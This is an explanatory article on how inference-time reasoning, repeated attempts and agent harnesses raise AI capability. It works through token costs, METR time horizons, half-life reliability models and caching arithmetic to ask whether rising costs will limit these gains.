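# Gains in AI capability from inference-time reasoning and agent harnesses, and whether rising costs will end them

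## What inference compute, reasoning models and agent harnesses are

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. By repeating this step, it can answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models over months and then sell access to them. Training fixes the model, but the quality of its work can still vary a good deal depending on how much it writes before settling on an answer, how many attempts it gets, and what software surrounds it. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation used to run a trained model on a task. Inference scaling means improving performance by using more inference compute on the same task. It has been a major source of progress since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, but its cost recurs with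 every use.

### Tokens and the bill

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Providers charge by the token. They usually charge several times more for output, the tokens a model writes, than for input, the tokens it reads, because a model can process its input all at once but has to produce its output one token after another. The bill for one request is:

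bill = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Prices differ between models and change often, so this example uses round numbers of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A user submits a 6,000-token contract and gets back a 1,000-token summary. The input costs 3 cents and the output 2.5 cents, for a total of 5.5 cents. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, which the user may never see, the bill is higher because providers charge for reasoning as output. The total is then 55.5 cents, about ten times as much for a summary of the same length.

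### What developers pay once and what users pay every time

Developers have two ways to improve the model itself. In pre-training, they train it on a vast amount of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the model) so that it predicts each next token better. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. RL works best where a program can do the grading, such as on maths problems with known answers or code that must pass a test. Spending more at inference gives the finished model more tokens to work with, without changing its parameters.

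Training is a one-time cost shared by all of a model's users. If a model costs $1 billion to train and performs 10 billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each task. If usage doubles, it adds only 5 cents. Inference costs money on every task, so the total grows with usage. At $2 of inference per task, 10 billion tasks cost $20 billion and 20 billion tasks cost $40 billion. Wider use therefore lowers the cost per task of capability gains from training, but gains from inference get cheaper only if token prices fall or the model needs fewer tokens.

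Training and inference overlap. RL training consists largely of running the model, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be graded. It also tends to produce models that write more per task, so a developer's one-time spending on training can raise the cost of every later use.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It tries an approach, runs into an error, then goes back and tries another. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a hard problem may need more computation than an immediate answer allows. Each token of reasoning adds another round of computation, and the model can read and build on what it has already written.

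Models can do much less when they can't write out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for models that had to answer without a written chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at the frontier on this test, got about half the questions right when they were ones that take a person about three minutes, and did worse on harder ones. Agents that can write out their reasoning and use tools now manage software tasks that take people many hours. The gap is very large, although the ratio between the two figures isn't meaningful because the two sets of tasks are different.

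Many reasoning models have a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that changes how much the model tends to write before it answers. The model's parameters are the same at every level. Two scores for one model can therefore reflect very different amounts of spending, and a score reported without its cost or effort setting is hard to interpret.

Reasoning models seem to have sped up progress, at least in some areas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it examined. All three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, which are best suited to RL training because answers are easy to check. Epoch did not find the same acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempted without external tools. However, it had only about a year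 of data from before reasoning models and could have missed a change.

### Harnesses and the agent loop

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text the model can see at a given moment) and determines when it stops. Some sources call it a scaffold. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as "LLM + Harness". The harness takes the model through repeated rounds of reasoning, acting and observing, without needing a person to prompt each round.

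Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that miscalculates sales tax. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model writes a command to open a file, and the harness runs it and adds the file's contents to the running text. The model reads the file and writes a correction, which the harness applies. The model then writes a command to run the program's tests. One test fails, so the harness adds the error message to the running text and the cycle starts again. It ends when the model reports that it has finished, or when the agent reaches its token budget, the most tokens it may use on one task.

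A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so in the simplest design the harness resends the whole running text at every step, and the user pays for it again. For example, an agent might start with 6,000 tokens and add 2,000 at each step, 500 that it writes and 1,500 from tool results. At the prices above, 20 steps use 500,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output, which costs $2.75. Forty steps use 1.8 million tokens of input and 20,000 of output, which costs $9.50. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the cost by about three and a half. Discounts for repeated text and harnesses that trim or summarise old material reduce the cost, but in long tasks the model still processes a lot of the same text repeatedly.

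*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the newsletter Latent.Space, reports that the newsletter used more than 20 billion tokens to try out one OpenAI model, and describes single agent threads that stayed coherent over billions of tokens. Its headline put the price of this AI engineer at under $6 an hour. That sounds cheap next to a human engineer, but the cost of a finished job also depends on how many hours it takes.

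### One long attempt or many

An agent can use inference compute serially, on one long attempt in which each step builds on the previous ones, or in parallel, on many separate attempts at the same task. Parallel attempts require a way to choose among the results, such as a test, a vote or a second model acting as a judge. Ten parallel attempts cost about ten times as much as one but need not take longer.

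Not all work divides up like this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Debugging a complex system can't be split up this way, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

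More attempts also help less than simple probability suggests. If an agent had an independent 50% chance on every try, four tries would give it a 94% chance of at least one success. But when METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few extra attempts would help only with the mixed third, so even with a perfect judge the success rate would stop at around two thirds.

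### The time horizon

METR is also responsible for the measure on which much of this debate rests. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

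P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where t is the time that the task takes a human, H is the time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human testers are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project would probably need less.

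*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about one hour. Redwood Research found a doubling time of 373 days for models that must answer without written reasoning, and even the fast end of its uncertainty range, 167 days, is slower than METR's trend. The tasks differ here too, but the comparison suggests that much of the growth comes from what models do with the tokens they write.

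The rate of growth is more certain than any single time horizon. A note published by METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

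It is much less certain how far the trend applies outside METR's tasks. METR measured horizons for visual computer use that were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and the results on those were poor. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. Naam criticizes the extrapolation more than METR's measurements, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that a 27-hour horizon applies to any office job.

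METR's chart plots horizons against release date, not cost. METR caps the tokens in each run and checks whether the cap was too low to measure the model's full ability. A longer horizon could therefore come from a better model, a larger token budget or both.

### Reading a logarithmic cost axis

Charts that show cost usually put it on a logarithmic axis, where $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 are evenly spaced. If an agent scores 40% at $1 per task, 50% at $10, 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000, the points form a straight line on this axis, which looks like steady progress. But the first ten-point gain costs an extra $9 per task, and the last costs an extra $900. On an ordinary axis, the same points would form a curve that rises sharply and then goes nearly flat. This pattern, known as log-linear returns, is common in inference scaling. It follows the formula score = a + b × log₁₀(cost), so the gain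 from one more dollar is roughly inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

Some charts use a logarithmic scale on both axes, for instance to plot time horizon against cost. The slope then shows how the cost of having AI do an hour's worth of human work changes as tasks get longer. If a tenfold budget buys a tenfold horizon, that cost is the same on long tasks as on short ones. If the line is shallower than that, the cost rises with task length. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis also need not mean equal difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

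Spending more on the same system moves it to the right along its curve. A better model or harness shifts the whole curve, so the same score costs less or the same money buys a higher score. A new release often combines higher spending with a better model or harness, and readers can't tell from the headline score alone how much each contributed.

Developers can repeat some of these gains, but others use up a one-time willingness to spend more. A buyer who pays 10 cents a task may well agree to pay $10 for better results. Another hundredfold increase would bring the price to $1,000 a task, and the one after that to $100,000, which is far more than a human expert would charge for most work. RL training may have a similar limit on the developers' side. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending.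 METR's November trend, still about tenfold a year, shows no such slowdown yet. If most of that growth comes from better models and harnesses, it could continue as long as developers keep finding improvements, but if most of it comes from larger budgets, it will end when buyers refuse the next increase.

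## How longer reasoning and repeated attempts raise success, and why each further gain costs more

Longer reasoning lets a model do calculations that don't fit into a single pass through its network, and extra attempts give it more chances to find a right answer. But on most sets of tasks, the cost of each further gain rises steeply.

### Why writing out the steps helps

Current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone makes 200 swaps, each between two cups. A model that has to give the final order immediately must work out the combined effect of all 200 swaps in one pass through its layers. If it writes down the order after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap to the order already in its text.

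Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many calculations it can do one after another. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on four problems. One of them, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division, doesn't need written steps because it splits easily into parts that a network can compute in parallel. The other three, including a mathematical version of the cup puzzle, apparently don't split up this way. On these, models that had to answer at once needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out their steps needed only a few.

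*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that how much a transformer gains from reasoning steps depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the problem. If the number grows only logarithmically, so that a problem a thousand times longer gets about ten more steps, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can handle kinds of problems that are probably out of reach otherwise. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of such results, therefore treats output length as a computational resource.

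These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, which training may not find. But the pattern also appears in real models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three small models without built-in reasoning on the same questions twice, once with room for little more than an answer and once with up to 2,048 tokens for working. On two sets of maths problems, written working raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. The largest model went from 40% to 94% on grade-school word problems. On two multiple-choice tests of mostly factual knowledge, the gain was between 0 and 4.6 points. Recalling a fact takes few dependent steps, which would explain the small gains, but the models may also have seen some of these questions in training.

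Writing out its steps also lets a model catch mistakes. After solving an equation, it can substitute its answer back into the equation and check whether both sides match. These checks use tokens, as do approaches the model tries and abandons.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A model can write out steps without any special training, but it may not use them well. Reinforcement learning makes useful habits more common, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

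*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 Microsoft Research study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, compared four conventional models with five reasoning models on eight kinds of task. One was 3SAT, a puzzle that requires setting many true-or-false variables to satisfy a long list of constraints. Solutions are easy to check but hard to find without backtracking. GPT-4o, a conventional model, solved 13% of the puzzles on average. With five attempts and a perfect judge to pick the best, it solved 35%. The reasoning model o3-mini solved 96% on average with a single attempt. The two models differ in more than their RL training, so that training may not explain the whole gap, but five attempts clearly did not make up for GPT-4o's lack of it.

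On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the gap looks much smaller. GPT-4o reached 74% with five attempts and a perfect judge to pick the right answer if any attempt found it, compared with an average of 78% for o3-mini. But GPQA questions have four options, and five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that extra attempts can replace reasoning.

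Whether longer reasoning helps also depends on what training rewards. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) examined models that answer questions about sound. As reasoning got longer, the untrained model's accuracy collapsed, while the accuracy of a model with standard RL training varied erratically, with no clear gain. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length up to a point. The best version peaked at 77.1% with a reasoning chain of only 35 to 40 tokens.

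### Repeated attempts and the log-linear curve

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63% and 300 give 95%. Each attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed, so later attempts add less. Even so, a few hundred attempts are enough for this task, and the budget does not need to keep growing tenfold.

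Benchmarks contain tasks of varying difficulty, which changes how the overall success rate rises with repeated attempts. For example, a benchmark might have five equal-sized groups of tasks, on which a model's chance of success per attempt is 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.

| Attempts per task | Chance of solving one task with p = 1% | Share of the mixed benchmark solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
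| 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 35% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 75% |

From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase adds about 20 percentage points, because it makes roughly one more group of tasks solvable. Under this log-linear pattern, going from 15% to 35% takes 90 extra attempts per task, and going from 55% to 75% takes 9,000.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the same thing in real data. On each maths problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Across the whole set it fell much more slowly, because the set included a long tail of problems that the models very rarely solved. This slower decline did not appear when one model was tested on a set without such a tail.

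Balachandran and colleagues' 3SAT results also fit this account. With the same 13% chance on each puzzle, GPT-4o would have solved 50% of them within five attempts each. It actually solved 35%, because some puzzles were much harder for it than others.

The steepness of the cost curve therefore depends partly on which tasks a benchmark's designers chose. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers seldom set the spread of difficulty deliberately. A buyer with one kind of task may face a much better or worse curve than the published one.

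*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The models are now obsolete, but the results still illustrate the effect well. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports from real software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, a gain of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o, at less than a third of the cost. But more attempts don't help if the chance of success on each one is effectively zero. The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

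Returns on a single long chain of reasoning often have a similar shape, as in the charts that OpenAI published with o1. A mix of tasks is probably part of the reason here too. If some problems take 1,000 tokens of reasoning, others 10,000 and others 100,000, each tenfold increase in the token limit lets the model solve one more group. Long chains also need more computation per token, because the model uses all the earlier text to produce each new token. By Brown and colleagues' approximation, a 70-billion-parameter model with the dimensions of Llama-3-70B needs about twice as much computation per token after some 53,000 tokens of text as it does at the start. Many newer designs reduce this extra computation.

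### Recognising the right answer

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is right, but a user still has to identify which one. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, and tests can do it fairly well for code, but most other work has no such tool.

Brown and colleagues tested a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a set of maths word problems. As they went from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they used majority vote or a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) to select an answer, the same hundredfold increase in attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly by less than one percentage point at most, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

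Voting levels off because more attempts only show more reliably which answer the model gives most often, and that answer may be wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. In ten attempts, the right answer might win the vote by luck. In 10,000, it will get about 500 votes to the wrong answer's 2,000. The success rate therefore reaches a plateau at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right, and more spending adds almost nothing. A reward model can fail in a different way, because scoring more answers gives it more chances to overrate a wrong one.

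When correct answers are rare, imperfect tests can pass more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model solves a programming task once in 1,000 attempts, and the tests pass every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones. A thousand attempts will produce about one correct program and ten wrong ones that pass. A user who picks a passing program at random gets a correct one about one time in eleven, and more attempts don't improve those odds. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In a set of 122 programming contest problems, the tests for 35 problems rejected solutions that were listed as correct.

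Better checking can therefore help more than extra attempts. Balachandran and colleagues found that all nine models they tested kept improving when a perfect judge chose among the answers, and gains continued in experiments with up to 50 times as many calls. The judge had access to the correct answers, so these results are an upper limit on what a user could get.

### The half-life model of long tasks

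Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this, based on METR's data. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, where the minutes are those a human would need. Success then halves with every T hours of task length, just as a radioactive material loses half its atoms in each half-life. For a task of L hours,

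P(success) = 2^(−L/T)

The half-life T is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

On average it takes 1/P attempts to get one success. If an attempt costs c dollars for each hour of task length, then

cost per success = c × L × 2^(L/T)

The table below uses a half-life of 2 hours, $10 of tokens per hour of task length, and a human who charges $100 an hour.

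| Task length | Success rate | Average attempts needed | AI cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 1.4 | $14 | $100 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 2 | $40 | $200 |
| 4 hours | 25% | 4 | $160 | $400 |
| 8 hours | 6.25% | 16 | $1,280 | $800 |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $40,960 | $1,600 |

The agent succeeds at an 8-hour task one time in 16, and at that length the human is already cheaper. Doubling the task to 16 hours doubles the human's cost but raises the agent's 32-fold. Even if token prices fell by 90%, the agent would still cost more than twice as much as the human on the 16-hour task, though it would be cheaper on the 8-hour one.

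A longer half-life helps far more, because T is in the exponent. If T rises from 2 hours to 4, the 8-hour task needs four attempts instead of 16 and costs $320. Fogelson and colleagues describe how a small improvement in reliability can lengthen the half-life this much. If an agent has to get every step right and fails on a fraction ε of them, it has an even chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% per step therefore doubles this horizon from 69 steps to 138.

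In this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. It completes tasks about one seventh as long as its half-life 90% of the time, and tasks about one seventieth as long 99% of the time. An agent with a 2-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under two minutes.

### Where the half-life model breaks down

The model depends on three assumptions, none of which holds exactly: the risk of failure is constant, the agent can't recover from a mistake, and every failure means paying for another full-length attempt.

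A constant risk implies that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Success therefore falls off more gradually with length than the half-life model predicts. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data that allowed the risk to change during a task. The revised formula is

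P(success) = 2^(−(L/T)^κ)

This is the half-life model when κ is 1, but when κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Ord gives estimates of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With κ = 0.6 and the same 2-hour horizon, the 8-hour task succeeds 20% of the time and costs about $390 per success, and the 16-hour task costs about $1,800 instead of $40,960. Short tasks succeed slightly less often than in the half-life model. Costs still rise faster than task length, but much less steeply than in that model.

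A mix of easier and harder tasks can produce the revised curve even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they go. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten. At a length of five hours, agents fail nearly all the tasks in the harder group, so almost all the remaining successes come from the easier one. The overall success rate falls more slowly from there, although the risk within each task never changes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves with this gradual shape cannot by themselves rule out a constant risk, or even a rising one.

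Repeated runs of the same task provide more evidence about whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. If the risk is constant, two successes on a 4-hour task are as likely as one success on an equally difficult 8-hour task. If the risk falls over time, the two 4-hour successes should be less likely. Zhao found no model in METR's data whose results clearly supported a falling risk. In the older of two data releases, the results for five frontier models suggested a rising risk. In the newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length, which the data can't confirm.

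Dividing the cost of one attempt by the average success rate can give far too low an estimate of the cost per success when some tasks are much harder than others, whatever the value of κ. If half of all tasks succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, the average success rate is 50%, which suggests two attempts per success. The true average is 5.6, because the hard tasks need ten attempts each on average. METR's runs of GPT-5, in which about a third of the tasks of one length failed every time, are an extreme case.

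The other two assumptions make the half-life model too pessimistic. Agents recover from some mistakes. METR's researchers read through failed runs and saw that an early GPT-4 model had often repeated actions that had already failed, while newer models were much better at changing course. Agents also don't always have to start over. Suppose the 8-hour task in the table consists of four 2-hour stages, with a reliable test after each. Every stage takes two attempts on average, at $20 per attempt, so the whole task costs $160 instead of $1,280. Cost then grows in proportion to the task's length, but only if the task divides into stages and the tests catch errors when they happen.

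When people have to check an agent's work, their time may cost more than the tokens. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through an example in which an agent uses $17.60 of computation per hour of task length. A person earning $150 an hour reviews every attempt, whether it failed or succeeded, and each review takes 20% of the time a human would need to do the task. Review therefore adds $30 per hour of task length, or 63% of the total, so free tokens would cut the total by only 37%. These figures are assumed, but the reviewer's share stays between 45% and 70% across the range the post considers plausible.

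### When more thinking adds nothing or does harm

Longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy as well as wasting money. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for such cases. Standard arithmetic benchmarks showed no harm from extended reasoning, so the researchers built five main tasks to expose it. They counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Some combinations of model and task met that standard. Because the researchers designed the tasks to bring out failures, the results do not show how often users would run into the problem.

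Kurtulush found that asking a 7-billion-parameter model for written reasoning cut its score on HumanEval, an ordinary test made up of short programming tasks, from 74% to 46%. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family improved from 62% to 85%. Whether longer reasoning helps seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

More often, the extra tokens don't help. Balachandran and colleagues found that the advantage of longer reasoning shrank as problems got harder. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored within three points of each other on a 2025 maths competition, although DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens. On the science test, all the reasoning models used more tokens on chemistry and biology than on physics, but did worse in those two subjects. The extra reasoning didn't necessarily cause the errors, because models tend to write more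 when they are stuck.

A fairer test runs the same model on the same tasks at different effort settings. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.5, which had to forecast 330 real events from the first three months of 2026 while a simulation fed it the news day by day. Accuracy improved as the effort setting rose to "high", but did not improve further at the top setting, "xhigh". This result covers one model on one benchmark, and accuracy could level off at a different setting on other tasks.

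In this case, a lack of information seems to have limited the model more than a lack of thinking time. At the top setting it got 24.8% of the forecasts right. Without the daily news it got 17.9%. When the researchers asked it about each event separately, on the day before the outcome was known, and let it search without limit, it got 31.2%. Limiting it to the results of a single search cut that figure by about half.

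## How agent harnesses change what a model can do, and at what cost

A harness can give a model information that longer reasoning can't, such as the contents of a file, the result of a test or today's news. Some parts of a harness cost almost nothing to run, while others make an agent read many times more text.

Developers relied on such additions before reasoning models existed. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after initial training, including tools, prompting and scaffolding. For most of the techniques, they estimated that achieving the same gain through more training would have taken over five times as much compute, and for some, over twenty times as much. They ran no experiments of their own, and the models of that time were much weaker than today's.

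### What the parts of a harness do

Tools let a model run commands, edit files, search the web or use other software. The simplest coding harnesses offer only bash, a command line through which the model can do almost anything else. Others add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four open models in a harness whose parts could be changed one at a time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked bug reports, the smallest model solved 25% with the separate tools and 10% with bash alone, while the largest solved 66% and 69%. Using bash alone also cut the largest model's cost per task from $2.33 to $1.11, apparently because the model could combine several operations in one command.

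A planning component makes the model write a to-do list and shows it the list again at every turn. Fan and colleagues found that this raised the smallest model's score from 14% to 25%. It barely changed the scores of the two strongest models but cut their costs by about 30%, mostly because the models did less redundant checking after editing the code.

Memory stores information outside the model's context, for example in a file of notes, and helps only if the model uses it. Fan and colleagues gave models a tool for retrieving old text that the harness had removed, but in more than half of the settings with this tool, the models never called it. Results were better on the travel-planning tasks in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where most of the harness's benefit came from a running record of the agent's state, a file of lessons from earlier runs and some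 new tools. Rules that blocked certain actions or checked the plan before the agent finished mostly made no measurable difference.

A system prompt gives the model general instructions, and a skill file adds instructions for one kind of task. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) cites two studies of skill files. One found an average gain of 16 percentage points across 84 tasks in 11 fields. The other, on ordinary software engineering, found that 39 of 49 skill files brought no improvement. Skill files probably help most where they contain knowledge the model lacks, and current models already know a lot about programming.

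Harnesses also handle failures. They can repeat a request that timed out, or step in when an agent keeps running the same failing command. Small omissions here can make tasks fail. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that one harness, OpenCode, did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. OpenCode solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks than two other harnesses with this model, though a higher limit recovered only some of the losses.

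Some harnesses call several models, or the same model several times, for a single step. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes Triframe, a harness in which one call suggests a strategy, several calls propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the best-rated action. The extra calls multiply the cost of each step and don't help every model. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, a simple loop without the extra calls. Other harnesses use subagents, separate model calls that search through files and return only what they find, which keeps the main agent's context short.

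### Why long runs are expensive

If each turn adds c tokens and the model re-reads the whole history at each of n turns, the total input is

c + 2c + 3c + … + nc = c × n(n + 1) / 2

With 2,000 new tokens per turn, an agent reads about 10 million tokens in 100 turns and about 40 million in 200.

The harness also sends its system prompt and tool descriptions to the model at every turn. Liu and Han measured these at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only bash. Over 100 turns, that adds 1.66 million tokens in Claude Code and 80,000 in mini-SWE-agent. Despite its short prompt, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens when running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and built up a longer history.

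Providers reduce the cost of re-reading through caching. They store the results of processing a text, and when the next request begins with the same text, they reuse them and charge less. Two vendors in Liu and Han's study charged 28.7% and 3.3% of the full input price for cached text. The table applies those rates to the example above, assuming a full price of $5 per million tokens and excluding the cost of output.

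| Turns | Input tokens | No caching | Cached text at 28.7% of full price | Cached text at 3.3% of full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1 million | $50.50 | $15.21 | $2.63 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $201.00 | $59.11 | $8.57 |

Caching makes long runs much cheaper, but the cost of re-reading the context still grows with the square of the number of turns. Even with caching, a run with twice as many turns costs more than three times as much.

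Compaction makes an agent's total input grow roughly in proportion to the length of the run. The harness replaces older parts of the history with something shorter, either by cutting old tool results down to stubs or by having a model write a summary. If the harness shortens the history to 20,000 tokens every time it reaches 80,000, the agent reads about 10 million tokens in 200 turns instead of 40 million, and about 20 million in 400 turns instead of 160 million. The saving in money is smaller, because caching covers only the text before the first change, and the provider charges full price to process the rewritten history. A summary can also leave out a detail that the agent needs later.

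Compaction can also improve results by keeping the history within the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Fan and colleagues found that with a 32,000-token window and no compaction, 79% of runs on SWE-bench Verified overflowed and ended early. Methods of shortening the history raised the success rate by an average of 36 percentage points. With a 128,000-token window, where far fewer runs overflowed, the gain was less than 3 points.

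The better results with a small context window came from longer runs, which cost more. Fan and colleagues' largest model went from solving 6% of tasks at $0.26 per attempt to 56% at $1.45, though the cost per solved task fell from about $4.06 to $2.61. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a harness that shortened old tool results and prompted the agent to change approach when it was stuck. With a window of 20,480 tokens, these changes raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. But the agent read more than twice as much text in total, so input per solved task rose instead, from about 0.88 million tokens to 1.12 million. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the agent solved about as many tasks with the changes (101) as without them (102).

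### Comparing harnesses with the model held fixed

Studies that run the same model in different harnesses differ on how much the harness affects scores. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which reports both accuracy and cost. HAL typically runs each model in a general-purpose harness and in one made for the benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, some harnesses matched the accuracy of the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. Across the benchmarks, after accounting for price and differences between benchmarks, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

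The effects also differed between models on GAIA, a test of web research and other assistant tasks, where switching harness made some models cheaper and more accurate and others worse. But on ScienceAgentBench, a specialised harness helped every model.

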